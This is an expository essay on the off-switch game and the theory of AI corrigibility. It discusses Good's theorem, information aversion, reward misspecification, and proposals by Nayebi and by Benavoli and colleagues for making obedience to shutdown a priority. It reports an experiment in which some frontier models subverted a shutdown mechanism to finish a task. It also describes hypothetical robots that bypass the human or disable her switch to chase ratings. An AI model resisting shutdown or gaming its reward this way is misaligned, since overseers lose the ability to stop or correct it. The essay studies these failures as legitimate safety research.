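Robbie waits for Harriet's answer because it may help him choose well. Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that information is always useful for improving a machine's decisions. The statistician I. J. Good proved roughly this in 1967 in "On the Principle of Total Evidence". Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the proof in a 1931 article by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. But Good's proof applies only to a certain kind of reasoner, and a real robot might not be that kind.

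### Good's theorem

Suppose someone has to choose one option, *f*, and can first learn which of several possible facts, *e*, is true. Good showed that

Σ<sub>e</sub> p(*e*) × max<sub>f</sub> E[*U*(*f*) | *e*] ≥ max<sub>f</sub> E[*U*(*f*)]

The left side is the expected utility of learning the fact and then choosing, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing now. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, explain that the proof works because an average of maximums is never lower than the maximum of the averages. The left side is strictly higher if the fact might change the choice.

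In Russell's example, the hotel is worth between −40 and +60, and the fact to be learned is whether Harriet would like it. Learning this before choosing is worth 18, the same as deferring to her, while choosing now is worth 10, the same as booking immediately. When Harriet always chooses correctly, the off-switch theorem is a special case of Good's theorem.

Good's theorem has three main conditions:

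1. The information is free, so learning it changes neither the available options nor their utilities.
2. The person choosing maximises expected utility.
3. That person is certain to update correctly on whatever she learns.

Neth mentions that the first could fail if Robbie's proposal changed what Harriet wants. His main argument concerns the other two.

### Robots that would rather not know

Designers might want a robot to give extra weight to the worst cases, or to use a range of probabilities when it has too little information to assign a single one. Neth points out that either kind of robot may turn down free information.

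Bradley and Steele's example has two urns with ten marbles in each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss picks an urn and someone draws a marble from it. A bet pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. However the marbles are divided, the chance of black is one half, so the bet's expected value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.

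Now suppose the gambler can find out for free which urn the coin picked. That urn may contain from zero to ten black marbles, so once she knows which it is, her chance of black ranges from 0 to 1, and the value of the bet from −1 to 3. If she judges each option by its lowest expected utility, she will refuse the bet and get 0. She can foresee this, so she would pay any amount less than 1 to avoid finding out. Bradley and Steele think that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, and they prefer a decision rule that sometimes permits it but never requires it.

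A robot can have exact probabilities and still refuse to look at further evidence before choosing. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, use a rule that the philosopher Lara Buchak developed. In one version, the chooser starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by the square of the probability of getting it. Suppose she holds one of 100 lottery tickets. A safe option pays $1,000 whichever ticket she has. A risky one pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. If she first learns whether her ticket is among the first eleven, she will take the risky option when it is. Before she looks, that plan is worth about $990 to her, less than the safe $1,000, so she prefers to take the safe option without looking. Buchak argues in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*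 that in such cases the risk of misleading evidence outweighs the benefit of looking.

Even a robot that maximises expected utility may refuse if it doubts its own updating. Neth (2023), in *Rational Aversion to Information*, shows that this can happen even to someone who always updates correctly, because Good's proof assumes she is certain that she will. An AI would have good reasons for doubt, because exact updating can take an impractical amount of computation and a capable machine would know that its hardware and software might fail.

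These examples weaken the original game less than they seem to. If Harriet always chooses rightly and her decision takes effect automatically, Robbie can't do better by booking at once or switching himself off than by deferring, whatever the hotel is worth. He can see this without using probabilities, and both of the cautious rules above would let him defer. So Neth's first argument applies only if another assumption also fails, for example if Harriet makes mistakes or Robbie has to interpret her answer himself.

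Caution can even make Robbie more willing to defer. For the hotel worth between −10 and +90, the squared version of Buchak's rule raises the error rate he will accept from about 1.2 per cent to about 2 per cent, because he gives more weight to the hotels she would dislike.

### Listening is different from deferring

Good's theorem compares choosing before learning something with choosing afterward, when the same options are available both times. A robot that defers loses the option of going ahead after hearing "no", which is why Neth treats valuing information and deferring as separate matters.

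The table shows what each arrangement is worth to Robbie for the −10 to +90 hotel. Neth discusses the first two cases. In the third, which this report adds, Robbie trusts Harriet completely but thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that he will mistake her answer for its opposite.

| Robbie's doubts | Book at once | Hear her answer, then decide | Let her decision take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about Harriet or himself | 40 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
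| Harriet's answer is wrong 2% of the time | 40 | 40 | 39.7 |
| He misreads her answer 2% of the time | 40 | 39.7 | 40.5 |

In the third case, Robbie would rather not hear an answer he has to interpret, but he would willingly leave Harriet a switch that cuts his power regardless of his interpretation. He has a reason to disable such a switch if he doubts Harriet, and a reason to keep it if he doubts himself. The popular claim concerns only doubt about the objective, which is different from both.

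### Neth's dilemma

Neth thinks that anyone trying to prove that AI systems will defer faces a dilemma. An interesting theorem can be proved by assuming that the machine maximises expected utility, is certain that it will update correctly and has perfect access to people's preferences, but few machines may meet such strong assumptions. Weaker assumptions cover more machines but prove little about them, because a machine may not defer if it thinks that people's answers could mislead it or that it could update wrongly. Neth leaves open whether anyone will find realistic assumptions that are still strong enough to prove something useful.

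If Harriet is perfectly reliable, it is enough to assume that Robbie prefers an option that is never worse and sometimes better, which is a fairly weak assumption about his decision rule. But real people make mistakes, and if Harriet can too, Robbie's choice depends on his probabilities and his attitude to risk. The dilemma is therefore more serious for assumptions about people than for assumptions about how the robot handles risk.

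An obvious reply is that designers should build robots that maximise expected utility. Similarly, one of the journal's referees suggested to Neth that if other decision rules are dangerous, people could do without them. Neth answers that many people care about risk and ambiguity and may want an AI acting for them to do the same, so it would be a significant loss if robots couldn't. The referee's argument is more convincing, because a travel assistant taking slightly more risk than Harriet would like seems a small drawback if it accepts shutdown.

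But choosing a decision rule doesn't make exact updating feasible. *Rational Aversion to Information* also suggests that a robot certain of its own updating would be overconfident. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, December 2025) argues that approximate updating is much better than none. In 1,000 simulated games, three methods of tracking uncertainty led the robot to similar decisions, while a robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. This is encouraging, but it doesn't restore the theorem's guarantee. Benavoli and colleagues treat it as an open problem that an AI might not update by Bayes' rule, or might decide not to update at all.

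The referee's reply also assumes that designers can decide how a machine will reason and what it will aim at.

### Getting the intended aim into the machine

In the off-switch game, the robot's only aim is to maximise Harriet's utility. A programmer can write that aim into a small simulation, but developers produce large AI models by training, which means adjusting a model until its behaviour scores well. A high score in training doesn't show which aim, if any, produces the behaviour.

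Suppose trainers reward Robbie whenever Harriet gives a booking a good rating. She usually rates highly what she likes, so he would make nearly the same bookings whether he aimed to please her or to get good ratings. Now suppose he finds a hotel with a fault she will discover only after she has rated it. He may be very unsure whether the hotel is good for her, but if he aims at ratings, that uncertainty doesn't matter to him. He expects a good rating if he books it and none if she stops him, so he has a reason to bypass her.

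This objection is more basic than the ones about priors and human error. Uncertainty about Harriet's preferences gives a machine a reason to defer to her only if it is trying to satisfy them. Russell himself raises the same problem when he says that theorems about real machines can't start by assuming a purpose.

The leading AI models of 2025 were far from being explicit players of assistance games. As Benavoli and colleagues describe the usual method, developers ask a person to choose between pairs of answers, train a second model to predict her choices, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In its standard form, the second model predicts a single score for each answer, with no probabilities over the different things she might want. Neth adds that nothing in the transformer, the design these language models use, obviously corresponds to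 maximising expected utility. The December 2025 paper also reports an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over a user's instructions. Nobody had built these models to meet the premises of the off-switch theorem, so the results don't refute it, but it also gives no assurance that they will accept shutdown.

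### Nayebi's ranked objectives

Some recent theorists reward obedience directly instead of relying on uncertainty alone. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University gives a robot five objectives, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding lasting side effects and doing the task. The robot scores +1 on the first if it waits for the human's decision, and −1 if it acts without her or switches itself off. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.

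The weights have to be far enough apart that the robot's combined gains on lower-weighted goals can't make up for failing to wait. Suppose the task is worth between −60 and +60, and the robot scores side effects as all or nothing. Weights of 243, 200, 122, 121 and 1 then meet Nayebi's conditions. If Robbie bypasses Harriet, he loses 2 × 243 = 486 points. He could gain at most 2 × 122 = 244 for truthfulness, 121 for side effects and 2 × 60 = 120 for the task, a total of 485, so he waits.

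Nayebi proves that in a one-round game where each player may know things the other doesn't, every optimal robot of this kind waits for the human, leaves the switch usable and tells the truth. Within those limits, it does the task as well as it can. The result holds however sure the robot is and however often the human errs, so it covers the confident Robbie who would override a fallible Harriet in the original game. It depends on the reward for waiting and on a known upper limit to the task's value, not on Robbie's uncertainty.

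Human judgement matters again in Nayebi's proof that Harriet doesn't lose on average. He assumes that she stops every plan that looks worse than shutdown, given what she knows, and that Robbie being off isn't harmful in itself. A careless Harriet would still control Robbie, but she might approve plans that harm her.

Another of Nayebi's theorems extends the guarantee to many rounds and to any new agents the robot creates. It allows for small errors in the robot's learned objectives and in its planning. But its conditions are very restrictive, which Nayebi doesn't point out. The gaps between the weights must be larger than anything the robot could gain in later rounds. Given the required order of the weights, this is possible only if the robot values a reward in the next round at less than a tenth of the same reward now. Under that condition, each extra round makes the upper bound on the probability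 of failure more than ten times as large. The theorem therefore gives no useful assurance about a robot that plans far ahead, which is the kind the coffee argument gives us reason to worry about.

Nayebi says his results are not a ready-made solution for current language models, and researchers still need to find good ways of teaching a model the five objectives. He also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one that an attacker has altered, will ever stop being corrigible, though it is feasible to check this over a limited number of steps.

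### Incomplete preferences and absolute priorities

Benavoli and colleagues keep uncertainty as a requirement and add two more. The first is that the robot must allow for *incomplete* preferences, meaning that a person may be unable to rank two options. Harriet might care about both comfort and price but have no fixed way of trading one against the other. If Robbie makes her choose between a comfortable hotel and a cheap one, she may answer differently on different days. Robbie will mistake this for error, even though she is perfectly rational by each standard, and so he will have less reason to defer to her.

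The remedy is to let her say that she can't compare them. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if she is otherwise rational, no alternative is then better than deferring by her standards taken together. This is weaker than the 2017 theorem. Suppose a hotel is worth +10 to her for comfort and −5 for price, compared with no booking. She turns it down in their model because it isn't better on both counts. Deferring therefore gives 0 on each, which is worse for comfort and better for price than booking at once. Neither option is better overall, so Robbie has no reason under their theorem to choose deferring over booking.

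Their other requirement is that a command to shut down must take absolute priority. A designer might seek the same effect with a large bonus for obeying. Suppose the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 30. The robot will obey if resisting would let it finish three more tasks, which are worth 90, but not if it could finish four, which are worth 120. Any finite bonus fails if the list of tasks is long enough. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 30 equals infinity plus 60, so the robot could no longer rank a better task above a good one.

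Benavoli and colleagues instead have the robot rank its options by whether they comply with the human's current instruction, and compare tasks only when options are tied on compliance. The term "non-Archimedean" in their title means that no improvement in the task can make up for a failure to comply. They prove that such a robot never blocks a shutdown the human has ordered or causes one she hasn't, and that it still prefers better tasks to worse ones.

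The proof assumes that the human's preferences about shutdown are independent of her preferences about the task. When the robot is also allowed to defer, the paper further assumes that her errors affect only her judgement of tasks, because a shutdown command is simple enough for her to get right. The command may be simple to understand, but she can still give it at the wrong moment. The paper relies on other arrangements to make shutdown safe, such as a qualified pilot who takes over when an autopilot is switched off.

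A robot might not learn this ranking from examples. If the examples leave out what the human had ordered, the robot will learn to favour or avoid shutdown in general, depending on which was more common in the examples. Benavoli and colleagues therefore suggest building the ranking into the robot, but leave how to do this to future work.

Absolute priorities also work badly when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot whose first rule was never to kill anyone might refuse to fetch coffee by car, since any drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think shutdown largely avoids this problem because the command is clear and its consequences are easier to model. But switches can fail, and a robot that put obedience above everything might spend all its time checking the wiring, since even a tiny improvement in reliability would outweigh any task. Nayebi's finite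 weights avoid this extreme, but they require a limit on the value of the task.

Both proposals fix a weakness in the off-switch game by making obedience valuable in its own right. They don't answer the objection about training, because a developer who can't reliably give a machine the aim of satisfying Harriet may be no better at training it to rank obedience first.

### More than one robot

When there are several robots, a robot can defer less to a more rational human. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) study two robots that can each act or ask a human to choose for them. If the robots can't interfere with each other, they become more willing to ask as the human becomes more rational. But if they might be in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each robot's best move depends on the other's, one of them can become less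 willing to ask.

They also model a robot that defends a computer network against an attacker and can ask a human which move to make. They conclude that if the human is rational and on the robot's side, the robot has a reason to ask as long as it is uncertain about the relevant payoffs. But under their own inequalities, it has a reason to ask only if it is unsure which of its moves is better. If it knows that one move is better but not by how much, it gains nothing by asking, just as Robbie gains nothing when he doesn't know whether a hotel is worth +10 or +60.
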